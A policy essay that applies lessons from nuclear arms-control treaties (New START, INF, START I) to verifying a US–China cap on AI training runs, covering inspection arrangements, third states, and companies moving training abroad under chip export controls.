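Under a two-party limit, no site has inspectors from more than one foreign state, so any dispute is between the inspecting state and the host. With more parties, inspectors from different states can also disagree with each other. Suppose a Chinese team counts 19,400 chips at an Indian data centre in March and a French team counts 20,000 in May. Both counts may be right, because chips could have come back from repair in between. The teams may also have used different counting methods, or one government may have had a political reason to find a shortfall.

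Extra inspectors catch more violations. Suppose that a team has a 60% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of reporting one at an honest site. One team per site would then falsely accuse 11 of 220 honest sites each year. If seven teams worked independently and any one report led to an accusation, they would detect almost every violation but would accuse about 66 honest sites. If four of the seven had to agree, false accusations would almost disappear and the chance of detection would be 71%. These figures overstate how well seven teams would perform, because whatever misleads one team will often mislead the others. Requiring four teams to agree also turns inspection into a vote, so a host could block an accusation if enough of the seven teams were friendly to it.

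A central body would avoid some of this. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argued in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states centralise more as their numbers grow, partly to avoid duplicating work. They also think a central body can help members judge whether a breach was deliberate or excusable. Leklem and Maheshwari add that a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The central body could still be wrong, and with only one report per site, nobody would have a second count to compare.

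Other arrangements lie in between. States can send a joint team that writes one report, as they do in the mutual evaluations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Any disagreement then takes place inside the team, before anyone has made a public accusation. Harack and colleagues also consider fitting a data centre with three devices that each record a fingerprint of the same network traffic. The inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party would each supply one, and all would receive an alert if the records differed. They think institutions are particularly valuable for complicated arrangements among three or more states, but they take no position on whether an AI agreement should have one.

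Conflicting findings would be easier to manage if states could respond to them separately. Koremenos and colleagues discuss Kenneth Oye's argument that a large group can break its dealings down into bilateral ones. This works for tariffs, since a country can punish one trading partner and leave the others alone. It works badly for a cap on training, which has to hold for every state at once even if inspections take place pair by pair. If the United States decided that India had cheated and resumed large training runs in response, it would also break its promise to China, even if China's inspectors had found nothing wrong in India. Koremenos and colleagues quote George Downs and David Rocke on the same problem, in which a violation by a third state forces the other two to suspend their own cooperation.

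### How arms control treaties chose their inspectors

The best statistics on whether larger treaties use international inspectors come from a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. In April 2026 the Centre invited about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals to spend two days looking for lessons for AI in the data. Two teams studied who carries out inspections.

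Two teams each analysed 99 verification mechanisms, meaning individual provisions for checking compliance, in agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, or 95%, were party-on-party. Leklem and Maheshwari found that institutional inspectors carried out 47.4% of the multilateral ones. That is 18 of 38 mechanisms, of which ten use a body that the treaty created and eight use an existing outside body. The other 20 use party-on-party inspection.

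Chennery and colleagues say the mechanisms come from 31 agreements, Leklem and Maheshwari say 33, and neither team explains the difference. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* mentions a first release in June 2024 and an enlarged one in June 2025, so the teams may have used different versions, although a larger version would probably contain more mechanisms too. The percentages are unaffected because both teams calculate them from the 99 mechanisms.

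Chennery and colleagues call the number of sides the dominant predictor of who inspects. Leklem and Maheshwari, who propose a new AI treaty organisation, offer the natural explanation that two parties can manage mutual inspection but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. The data fit this explanation, but also others. Many of the bilateral agreements were between Washington and Moscow, which both had large intelligence services and strong reasons to check for themselves. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements on the strength of their verification and credits the high scores of START I, New START and the INF Treaty to this political symmetry. It argues that party-on-party inspection suited the two superpowers because they were evenly matched, and that the number of parties was incidental.

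The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which received the fourth-highest score in that study, fits the pattern less well. Several powers negotiated it, the obligations fell mainly on Iran, and the IAEA did the inspecting. One strong multilateral case cannot establish a rule, but it is evidence against the idea that only evenly matched rivals accept thorough checks.

The sample is also narrower than the figure of 99 mechanisms suggests. A treaty with several kinds of inspection appears several times, so the observations are not independent. Agreements without verification don't appear, and *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of the Centre's 128 agreements have no oversight of any kind. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The pattern therefore depends heavily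 on the 1990s, an unusual decade in which governments were willing to accept inspectors of either kind.

The most serious limitation for a treaty on AI is that the data divide agreements only into bilateral and multilateral. A treaty among five states and one among 190 fall into the same group, so the figures cannot show at what size party-on-party inspection becomes impractical. Having more than two parties does not by itself rule out such inspection, since 20 of the 38 multilateral mechanisms rely on it. Some of those treaties used quotas to limit the number of visits.

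## How two-party nuclear treaties treated third states

Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear weapons through two-party treaties for most of the half-century after 1972. Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons throughout, and several other states had American or Soviet missiles on their soil. Negotiators mostly left these states out of the treaties and promised not to use them to get around the limits. Where inspectors needed to enter a third state, the two governments asked for its consent. When the Soviet Union broke up and left its weapons in four countries, all four joined the START I treaty. None of these methods required every state to inspect every other.

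### New START's rules for other states

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect the following February. The text appears in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaties and official statements. The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

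Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Ten could be at working bases, where inspectors compared the number of warheads on a missile with the number declared. The other eight could be at places such as storage sites, test ranges and former bases. Every six months the two governments exchanged a full database of their forces.

Two articles deal with other states. Article IV bars each party from basing its strategic weapons outside its own territory, although submarines may call at foreign ports and bombers may visit foreign airfields if their owner gives notice. Because of this rule, inspectors never needed a third state's permission to enter a site. Article XIII forbids the parties to transfer strategic weapons to anyone else. Together the articles stop a party from moving surplus weapons to an ally, but they don't limit the weapons an ally builds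 for itself.

Article XIII also exempts "patterns of cooperation" that already existed when the parties signed. The exemption names no country, but Britain was the obvious beneficiary. The United States agreed in 1962 to supply Polaris missiles for British submarines, and in the 1980s Britain chose the American Trident to replace them, according to Zubenko's *Beyond the Bilateral* (2025), a history published by the PIR Center in Moscow. New START lists the Trident II among the American missiles it limits, so supplying it to Britain would have broken the treaty without the exemption.

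The missiles on British submarines did not count towards the American limit of 700 either. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, having earlier planned to reduce it to 180, which New START did not prohibit. But the exemption covered only arrangements that existed when the treaty was signed, so the United States could not have begun supplying Trident missiles to a second ally.

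States outside New START could still hinder its inspections. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, complaining, among other things, that American allies had closed their airspace to the planes carrying its inspectors. Its crews also had trouble getting visas for the countries where they had to stop. The United States replied that it had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June. Even if the complaint was a pretext, inspectors have to cross other countries to reach a site, and those countries had no obligations under New START.

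### The quarrel over British and French forces

The Soviet Union never fully accepted that its treaties with the United States should ignore Britain and France. It first raised the issue during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led to a five-year freeze on missile launchers in May 1972. The protocol in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950.

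Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov read out a statement explaining why the Soviet ceiling was higher. He said the Soviet Union accepted a total of 50 submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its NATO allies. The Americans then had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies went beyond the submarines they already had or were building, the Soviet Union would claim the right to build more. He said the higher Soviet ceiling "only partially compensates" for the Western advantage, which also included American submarine bases in Europe.

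The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Semenov repeated his statement on the day of the signing, and Smith rejected it again. Both governments still signed the same launcher limits. Moscow could treat its extra launchers as compensation for the British and French ones, and Washington could tell its allies that it had conceded nothing on their behalf. The disagreement did no immediate harm because the freeze was short and the allied forces were small.

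Moscow raised the issue of British and French forces again during the SALT II talks, which began in November 1972. Zubenko finds little sign of detailed discussion, and thinks Soviet diplomats mostly used those forces as leverage on other issues, such as whether the treaty should limit their new Backfire bomber. This is more convincing from a Russian institute than from an American one. By her count, Britain and France each had 64 submarine missiles in 1975, with 192 and 64 warheads respectively.

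Neither Britain nor France wanted to join. Both were still building the forces they thought they needed to survive a first strike and retaliate, and they feared that a ceiling shared with the United States would tie them more closely to American war plans. Moscow also wanted Washington to stop helping the British and French nuclear programmes, which would have hurt Britain most. The talks made Washington more cautious about sharing technology, and London and Paris responded by exploring cooperation with each other, including on a joint missile in 1973, which they never built.

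In the 1980s the dispute shifted to missiles based in Europe. During the negotiations on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the Soviet Union insisted on counting British and French weapons as though they were American, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). The United States refused. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted a treaty that abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but did not limit British or French forces.

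West Germany's Pershing IA missiles were harder to ignore because the United States held their nuclear warheads. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the Soviet Union wanted a multilateral treaty that would make West Germany scrap the missiles, while the United States insisted on a bilateral one. Chancellor Helmut Kohl broke the deadlock in August 1987 by announcing that West Germany would dismantle them once the two superpowers had eliminated theirs. The White House told the Senate that this decision was completely separate from the treaty and not legally binding on the parties.

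West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria destroyed their own missiles of this kind between 1991 and 2002. None had joined the treaty, and its inspectors did not check the destruction. A third state's voluntary promise can therefore make a two-party agreement possible without the state joining it, as long as the two parties are willing to trust the promise without verification.

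The dispute over British and French arsenals resumed after New START. In 2013 Obama proposed further cutting American and Russian deployed warheads by up to a third, and Russian officials replied that other nuclear states should be involved. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said Russia would need to know how to account for British and French arsenals before it discussed the subject again. A day after the treaty expired in 2026, the Russian delegation in Geneva said British and French involvement in any multilateral talks was of "fundamental importance".

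### The American demand to include China

By 2019, the United States also objected to leaving out a third state. President Trump told his staff that April to develop proposals for arms control that would include China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). His administration considered letting New START lapse while it negotiated a three-way replacement, and failed to agree with Russia on a short extension in 2020. President Biden extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

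New START inspections never resumed. Russia had sent no notice of an inspection since February 2020, and it refused an American one in August 2022. After Putin suspended Russia's participation, Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and in June 2023 the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but it had no inspections in its last three years.

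In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, reports that Trump turned the offer down. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day an American official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that it had covered "exactly zero Chinese nuclear weapons" and that China was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He argued that China had used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal.

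No legal limit has replaced the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months ended in August. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The same organisation wrote in a December editorial that no negotiations were under way in any format.

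The Shenzhen meeting suggested what China might ask for. Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, China asked whether the United States would cut 2,000. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts, although Xi's statement before the meeting didn't repeat this condition. A state with a much smaller force has little reason to accept a freeze, and the larger powers are reluctant to cut their forces to its size.

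### How much the two parties need to hold

These events seem to support the rule that two states can leave all others out of a treaty only while they hold most of the weapons. Public estimates put the world's nuclear stockpiles in the mid-1980s at more than 60,000 warheads, about 98% of them held by the United States and the Soviet Union. By early 2025, the United States and Russia had about 8,000 of the roughly 9,600 warheads in military stockpiles, or 83%. Two-party arms control was at its most productive early in this period and had stopped by the end.

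The rule doesn't fit the details well. The United States and Russia still hold far more than half of the world's warheads, and Moscow complained most strongly about Britain and France when those two held around 1%. Washington extended New START in 2021 even though it had been worried about China for at least two years. Inspections stopped because of the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine, not because of the size of China's arsenal.

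A better measure is how a third state's forces compare with the treaty limit. China had about 240 warheads in 2010, roughly 15% of the 1,550 that New START allowed each side. If it reaches 1,000 by 2030, that share will be about 65%. Britain and France together have about 500, or a third of the limit, whereas a similar number in the 1980s was about 1% of the Soviet stockpile. The New START percentages are overstated because they compare whole stockpiles with deployed warheads, but third states' forces clearly mattered more as the two parties cut their own.

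A third state's alignment also matters. The Soviet Union objected to British and French submarines because it expected to face them together with American ones. The United States worries that it might have to deter China, a separate rival, at the same time as Russia. A neutral state with as many warheads would probably have caused less trouble.

A US–China limit on AI training that leaves out other states could fail even while the two countries hold most of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's latest estimate, a little over four-fifths of that compute is on their territory, which is close to the American and Russian share of warheads today. Nuclear deterrence depends on the total number of warheads, so a few hundred more on one side change little when the other has thousands. A training cap, however, applies to each run separately, and a third state could exceed it with a single run. A 100-day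 run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need only about 2% of the AI compute that the world had at the start of 2026.

### Soviet inspectors at American bases in Europe

The INF Treaty had to deal with third states because all nine American operating bases for the missiles it covered were in Western Europe: four in West Germany, two in Britain, and one each in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union had six missile bases in East Germany, one in Czechoslovakia, and many more at home. The treaty called these seven states "basing countries", a term it defined as any country, other than the two parties, where the missiles were located after 1 November 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). A party therefore could not escape inspection by moving its missiles home before the treaty took effect.

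Three days after signing the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union, the United States signed an agreement in Brussels with five allies to admit Soviet inspectors to their territory. The *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (U.S. Government, 1987) required the allies only to help the United States carry out its treaty obligations on their territory. The United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for what happened at its bases.

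Much of the agreement sets deadlines. The hosts had 15 days to object to a name on the Soviet list of inspectors, on grounds such as a past crime or expulsion, and 25 days to issue visas. For each inspection, the United States passed on the Soviet request and the host had 90 minutes to approve the flight. Once the team had landed and named the site it wanted to see, the host had to help it get there within nine hours. The United States did not have to tell the host which site the team had chosen until an hour before it set off, which left little time to warn the base.

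The hosts also gained some protection. They could examine the inspectors' equipment, choose the route to the site and ask for a briefing afterwards. If an inspector broke the rules, the hosts could ask the United States to have them disqualified. The United States promised not to accept any change to the inspection rules that affected the hosts without their agreement, so Belgium, for example, could veto some changes to a treaty it hadn't signed.

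Because the Soviet Union was not a party to the Brussels agreement, it also needed consent directly from each host state. Belgium exchanged notes with the Soviet Union on 19 February 1988, and its government included them in the papers it put before parliament (De Kamer 1988). Belgium therefore consented through two documents, one with the United States, which owned the missiles, and one with the Soviet Union, which wanted to inspect them.

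The Soviet side worked the same way. East Germany agreed to American inspections in an exchange of notes with the United States on 23 December 1987, and Czechoslovakia did so on 5 January 1988. The Soviet Union made its own arrangements with both countries.

Nine states took part, which makes 36 possible pairs, but only the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Adding a host required its consent and some local arrangements, but not another inspection service. Richter notes that the hosts still carried a considerable burden. They had to set up new units in their armed forces and ministries, keep staff available at short notice, and answer messages at any hour. However, each superpower could make only 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. According to Verdragenbank (1987),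 the Dutch government's treaty database, the Brussels agreement ended on 1 June 2001, 13 years after it began.

The hosts had good reasons to accept inspections. The agreement would remove Soviet missiles aimed at them, and the bases belonged to an ally they wanted to keep close. In return, they allowed temporary visits to a few sites. A host that gained less, or had to admit inspectors indefinitely, might have asked for more.

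### Four states in place of the Soviet Union

START I, which President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later. Most of its long-range weapons were in Russia, but about 1,900 warheads were in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer than 100 in Belarus. Ukraine briefly had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

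On 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a protocol in Lisbon under which the four former Soviet republics jointly took over the Soviet Union's obligations under START I. The United States did not want to treat START I as a Russian treaty with some weapons stationed abroad, since Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would then have had no obligations. The four republics kept the single Soviet ceiling and agreed to work out among themselves how to meet it and how to allow inspections on all their territories. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

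The Lisbon Protocol solved the counting problem quickly, but carrying it out took longer. Russia refused to bring START I into force until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ukraine held out for compensation and security guarantees. It agreed only after Russia had promised fuel for its power stations in exchange for the warheads, and the United States, Russia and Britain had given assurances about its borders. START I took effect on 5 December 1994, two and a half years after the protocol was signed, and the last warheads left Belarus for Russia in 1996. New START's preamble, published in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, credits all five states with carrying out the earlier treaty.

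The INF Treaty went through a similar change. The United States regarded twelve former Soviet republics as successors to it, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Six of them had sites that inspectors could visit, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took an active part. The others had none of the missiles the treaty covered and apparently saw little reason to attend its meetings.

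Accession kept the number of inspecting relationships low, because the four successor states did not inspect one another under START I. It also left the hardest allocation problem, how to divide the ceiling, to the states that shared it. But the circumstances were unusual, because the treaty already covered the weapons on the new members' soil, and they could not easily have used the weapons they were giving up. They were also new states that wanted recognition and money. An established state with its own programme would have more to lose, and would know that Russia, one of the countries that gave Ukraine assurances in 1994, seized Crimea in 2014.

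### A data centre in Abu Dhabi

Suppose the United States and China agree to a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on any single training run, and an American company operates a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. A rule modelled on New START's Article IV would forbid either party's companies to train above the cap abroad. The American company could still use the site to answer customers' questions or train smaller models, but Chinese inspectors would need the Emirates' permission to enter and check compliance.

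Copying the exemption for existing cooperation would be a serious mistake. In the British case, it covered a few dozen missiles when each party could deploy 700. The planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi would hold almost seven times as many chips as a 100-day training run at the cap would need. If the United States had signed contracts for the site before the treaty, it could claim the exemption covered the whole project.

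The INF arrangement fits this case much better. The Emirates would sign an agreement with the United States to admit Chinese inspectors, and exchange notes with China confirming it. The inspectors would send their request to Washington, which would pass it to Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati authorities would issue visas, check equipment and escort the team. The Emirates would not have to inspect anyone or limit their own AI projects. They might find this easier than the NATO allies did, since they have good relations with both China and the United States.

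The American military controlled the missiles and bases in Europe, so Washington could promise that Soviet inspectors would see them. In Abu Dhabi, G42 probably owns the chips. The United States could order the American developer to cooperate, but it would need the Emirates to order G42 to open its records. The agreement would therefore have to require more of the host government than the Brussels agreement required of Belgium.

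The inspections would also have no natural end. The INF hosts knew that the missiles would be gone within three years and the inspections within thirteen, while a data centre would stay open and keep replacing its chips. The Emirates would host Chinese officials at a valuable commercial site for as long as the cap lasted, and would probably want something in return. Full accession would make sense only if an Emirati company began planning its own runs near the cap.

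### A developer in Britain

If a British company owned enough chips in Britain to train above the cap, whether the cap could apply would depend on who controlled the company. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American firm, so the United States would be the controlling state and could apply the cap to it. Britain would only need to admit inspectors, as it did at its two missile bases. Neither party could apply the cap to an independent British company, so Britain's consent to inspections would give them nothing to inspect.

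If a US–China AI treaty left Britain out, China would probably argue, as Semenov did in 1972, that a close American ally should count on the American side. Moscow could treat its extra launchers as compensation, but a cap on the size of training runs leaves no room for a similar concession. China would have to be allowed to train a larger model than the United States could, which would defeat the purpose of the cap because the larger run would be just as dangerous whatever the reason for allowing it.

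Britain could instead make a promise like Kohl's, to enforce the same cap at home as long as the United States and China kept to theirs. It could do this quickly, without negotiating inspection rights or accepting a place under an American quota. Without treaty inspections, China would have to rely on its own intelligence to check compliance. That might be enough while no independent British company was close to the cap, but it would be much less adequate once one was.

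If Britain joined a US–China AI agreement, China could carry out inspections there. Britain has refused to join nuclear limits for fifty years, but its reasons for refusing would be weaker for AI. If the cap applied equally to every company, Britain would not have to share a national ceiling with the United States, and it would not be giving up an existing frontier programme. Joining would be much easier before a British developer reached the cap, because after that the government would be under pressure to protect the company.

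## Moving training abroad under a two-party limit

A cap that bound only the United States and China would give companies from both countries a reason to train in third states. An American developer that wanted to go above 10²⁷ FLOP could look for a country that had enough chips and was not bound by the treaty. New START closed the equivalent gap by forbidding either party to base its strategic weapons abroad. But a ban on training abroad would have to specify whose conduct it covered, because several companies may have a stake in one data centre, whereas governments own their missiles.

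### Four ways to train abroad

The most obvious way to move training abroad is for a developer to build its own data centre in another country, though its home government could still give it orders there.

Renting chips is a quicker way to move training abroad. The developer sends its code and data over the network to a foreign cloud company's chips and gets the finished model back the same way, so no hardware crosses a border. The home government can demand the developer's records, but the cloud company holds the logs of what the chips did, and it is under the host state's jurisdiction.

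A developer could also have a foreign partner do the training run. Suppose an American company gave an Emirati company its training code and lent it twenty engineers, the Emirati company trained a model above the cap, and the American company then licensed the model. Formally, the American company would not have trained it. A treaty could count help with training as training, but inspectors would struggle to prove that a company had helped if it mostly contributed its engineers' knowledge.

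Finally, a developer could split a run across data centres in several countries, with the centres training the same model and exchanging results at intervals. Slow connections would waste some of the computing. The cap would apply to the whole run, but each host country would know only about its own share, so nobody could show a violation without records from most of them.

### The chips and power for one run

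A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running at 40% of that speed, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore takes about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 400 MW.

One large campus can supply that. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, where newer hardware does more work per watt, could finish the run in 50 days, or in 100 days with half its chips. The full gigawatt planned for Abu Dhabi would take about two weeks.

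Few sites outside the United States are that large yet, but a smaller site with about 145,000 chips could finish the run in 200 days. If four countries shared a 100-day run, each would supply about 72,000 chips and 100 MW, no more than many commercial data centres already use.

### What Chinese developers have done since 2025

The best evidence that companies move training in response to rules comes from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia (also published in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*). According to Reuters' summary, *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*, the companies leased space in data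 centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. Training abroad had risen steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had been selling to Chinese customers.

The report relied on two people with direct knowledge, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Tanna, 2025, *Top Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips*). Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, later wrote that the two companies "seem to have primarily relied" on remote access to chips in South-East Asia for their most advanced models. The researchers may have drawn partly on the same reporting.

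The presence of Chinese companies in the region's data centres is much better documented. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that American controls restrict chip shipments but not the movement of data.

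Estimates of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad vary widely because nobody publishes lists of tenants. Alicia Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) links 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of the rented computing is in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If both estimates are about right, Chinese companies rent around 640,000 H100-equivalents abroad, enough for two training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once if the chips were in the right places.

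Evidence for the Gulf is thinner. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that data centres in the Middle East and South-East Asia have sold remote access to customers in countries such as China, but it names none of them. The best-known foreign developer in the Gulf is OpenAI, and nothing suggests that it went there to escape a limit on training.

Chinese developers went abroad because they could not buy enough good chips at home, and renting them was lawful. This is good evidence that companies will use a legal gap within months, but weaker evidence that they would defy their own government. Beijing had little reason to stop them, whereas under a cap it would have promised to. The Carnegie researchers think Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries, even where American sites are available, because Washington can collect intelligence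 more easily on its own soil. Under a cap, a company that wanted to hide a training run would probably choose its host country on the same basis.

### Territory, headquarters and chips

A treaty could reach these arrangements through the place where the training happens, the headquarters of the company responsible, or the supply of chips.

| Way of training | Ban on each party's territory | Ban on each party's companies | Conditions on chip supply |
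|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site abroad | No effect | Covered | Covered if a party controls the chips |
| Rented foreign cloud | No effect | Covered if the ban includes renting | Covered if the conditions include customers |
| Foreign partner | No effect | Doubtful | Covered only if the conditions limit what the partner trains |
| Run split across countries | Covers only the share at home | Covered, if someone can add up the shares | Covered if linked sites count together |
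| Independent developer in a third state | No effect | No effect | Covered only if the conditions limit what the developer trains |

A territorial ban is the easiest to inspect, because each government can open its own sites, and the weakest against relocation.

A ban on companies still applies when a developer moves its training abroad. The United States already uses headquarters in this way, though for a different purpose. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement into a new worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. According to an article on the legal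 website Mondaq, this led exporters to doubt whether the 2023 requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement still applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. Genuine operators of existing data centres could keep using their chips until further notice.

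The guidance did not cover renting, so a Malaysian company could buy the chips and lease them to ByteDance, because ByteDance would never receive an export. The location of a company's headquarters can also be a poor indicator of who controls it. DayOne is headquartered in Singapore, but Garcia Herrero counts it as a China-linked operator, mainly because of its business with ByteDance. A test based on a company's ultimate parent would cover subsidiaries but not a foreign company that depends on one Chinese customer.

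Washington can't regulate Alibaba directly, so the headquarters rule works only because Washington can regulate Nvidia. Under a two-party limit, each government would regulate its own companies, which is a firmer basis. Beijing could forbid Alibaba to exceed the cap anywhere in the world, on its own chips or rented ones, and Washington could do the same to OpenAI. Verifying compliance would be difficult because the evidence would often be in a third state.

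### American law on renting chips

Until November 2026, American law largely did not restrict renting computing power. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), printed in the Congressional Record, would let BIS control remote access to restricted chips directly. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on its version by 30 July, according to Freshfields. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but thinks the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

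The Carnegie researchers had argued that BIS could already act by attaching conditions to chip exports, and it has now done something similar. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries, and the rule took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or the other listed countries. An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 0.3% of a 10²⁷-operation training run.

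The rule also closes some of the routes described above. Linked data centres count together, which makes splitting a run less useful. An operator that bought chips for another purpose needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Sales of advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need licences, although buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

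Several gaps remain. The rule applies only if the supplier knows what the chips will be used for, and it exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. A company could fill a data centre under that exemption and later train a language model there. This would break the rule but might go unnoticed without an inspection. Chinese-made chips generally fall outside American control, and restricting their export would require China's agreement. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's and Cambricon's chips at 55% to 75% below the H100's, so a 10²⁷ training run on them would take roughly 640,000 to 1.2 million chips.

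The most serious problem for a two-party limit is that the rule restricts only one side. China has no comparable power over American developers, because American companies design their chips and a Taiwanese company makes them. Beijing would have to rely on Washington to cut off an American company that trained above the cap in Abu Dhabi. Washington attaches conditions to the chips it licenses for the Gulf, but it chooses those conditions itself.

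### How one draft agreement treats states outside

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect a two-party limit to fail. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under a US–China agreement without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that the next developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years".

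The draft's thresholds would make it much easier to move training abroad than a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would. The draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 H100s for 100 days and 0.4 MW of power, which a university in almost any country could supply. The draft therefore also bans any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

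States that join would accept a version of hub-and-spoke inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have to attend a monitored run in person and approve it in writing before it began, and either could refuse. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that could add others later. Each party would also promise not to permit runs above the threshold by any entity "within its jurisdiction", a phrase the draft does not define and a treaty would need to. If it means territory, an American company training in a non-member state could continue, but if it includes companies by headquarters, the company would be in breach.

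Under the draft, members would first restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay out. They could then impose sanctions and visa bans, and eventually use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. States that join could get security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress every other developer if both countries were very worried about superintelligence.

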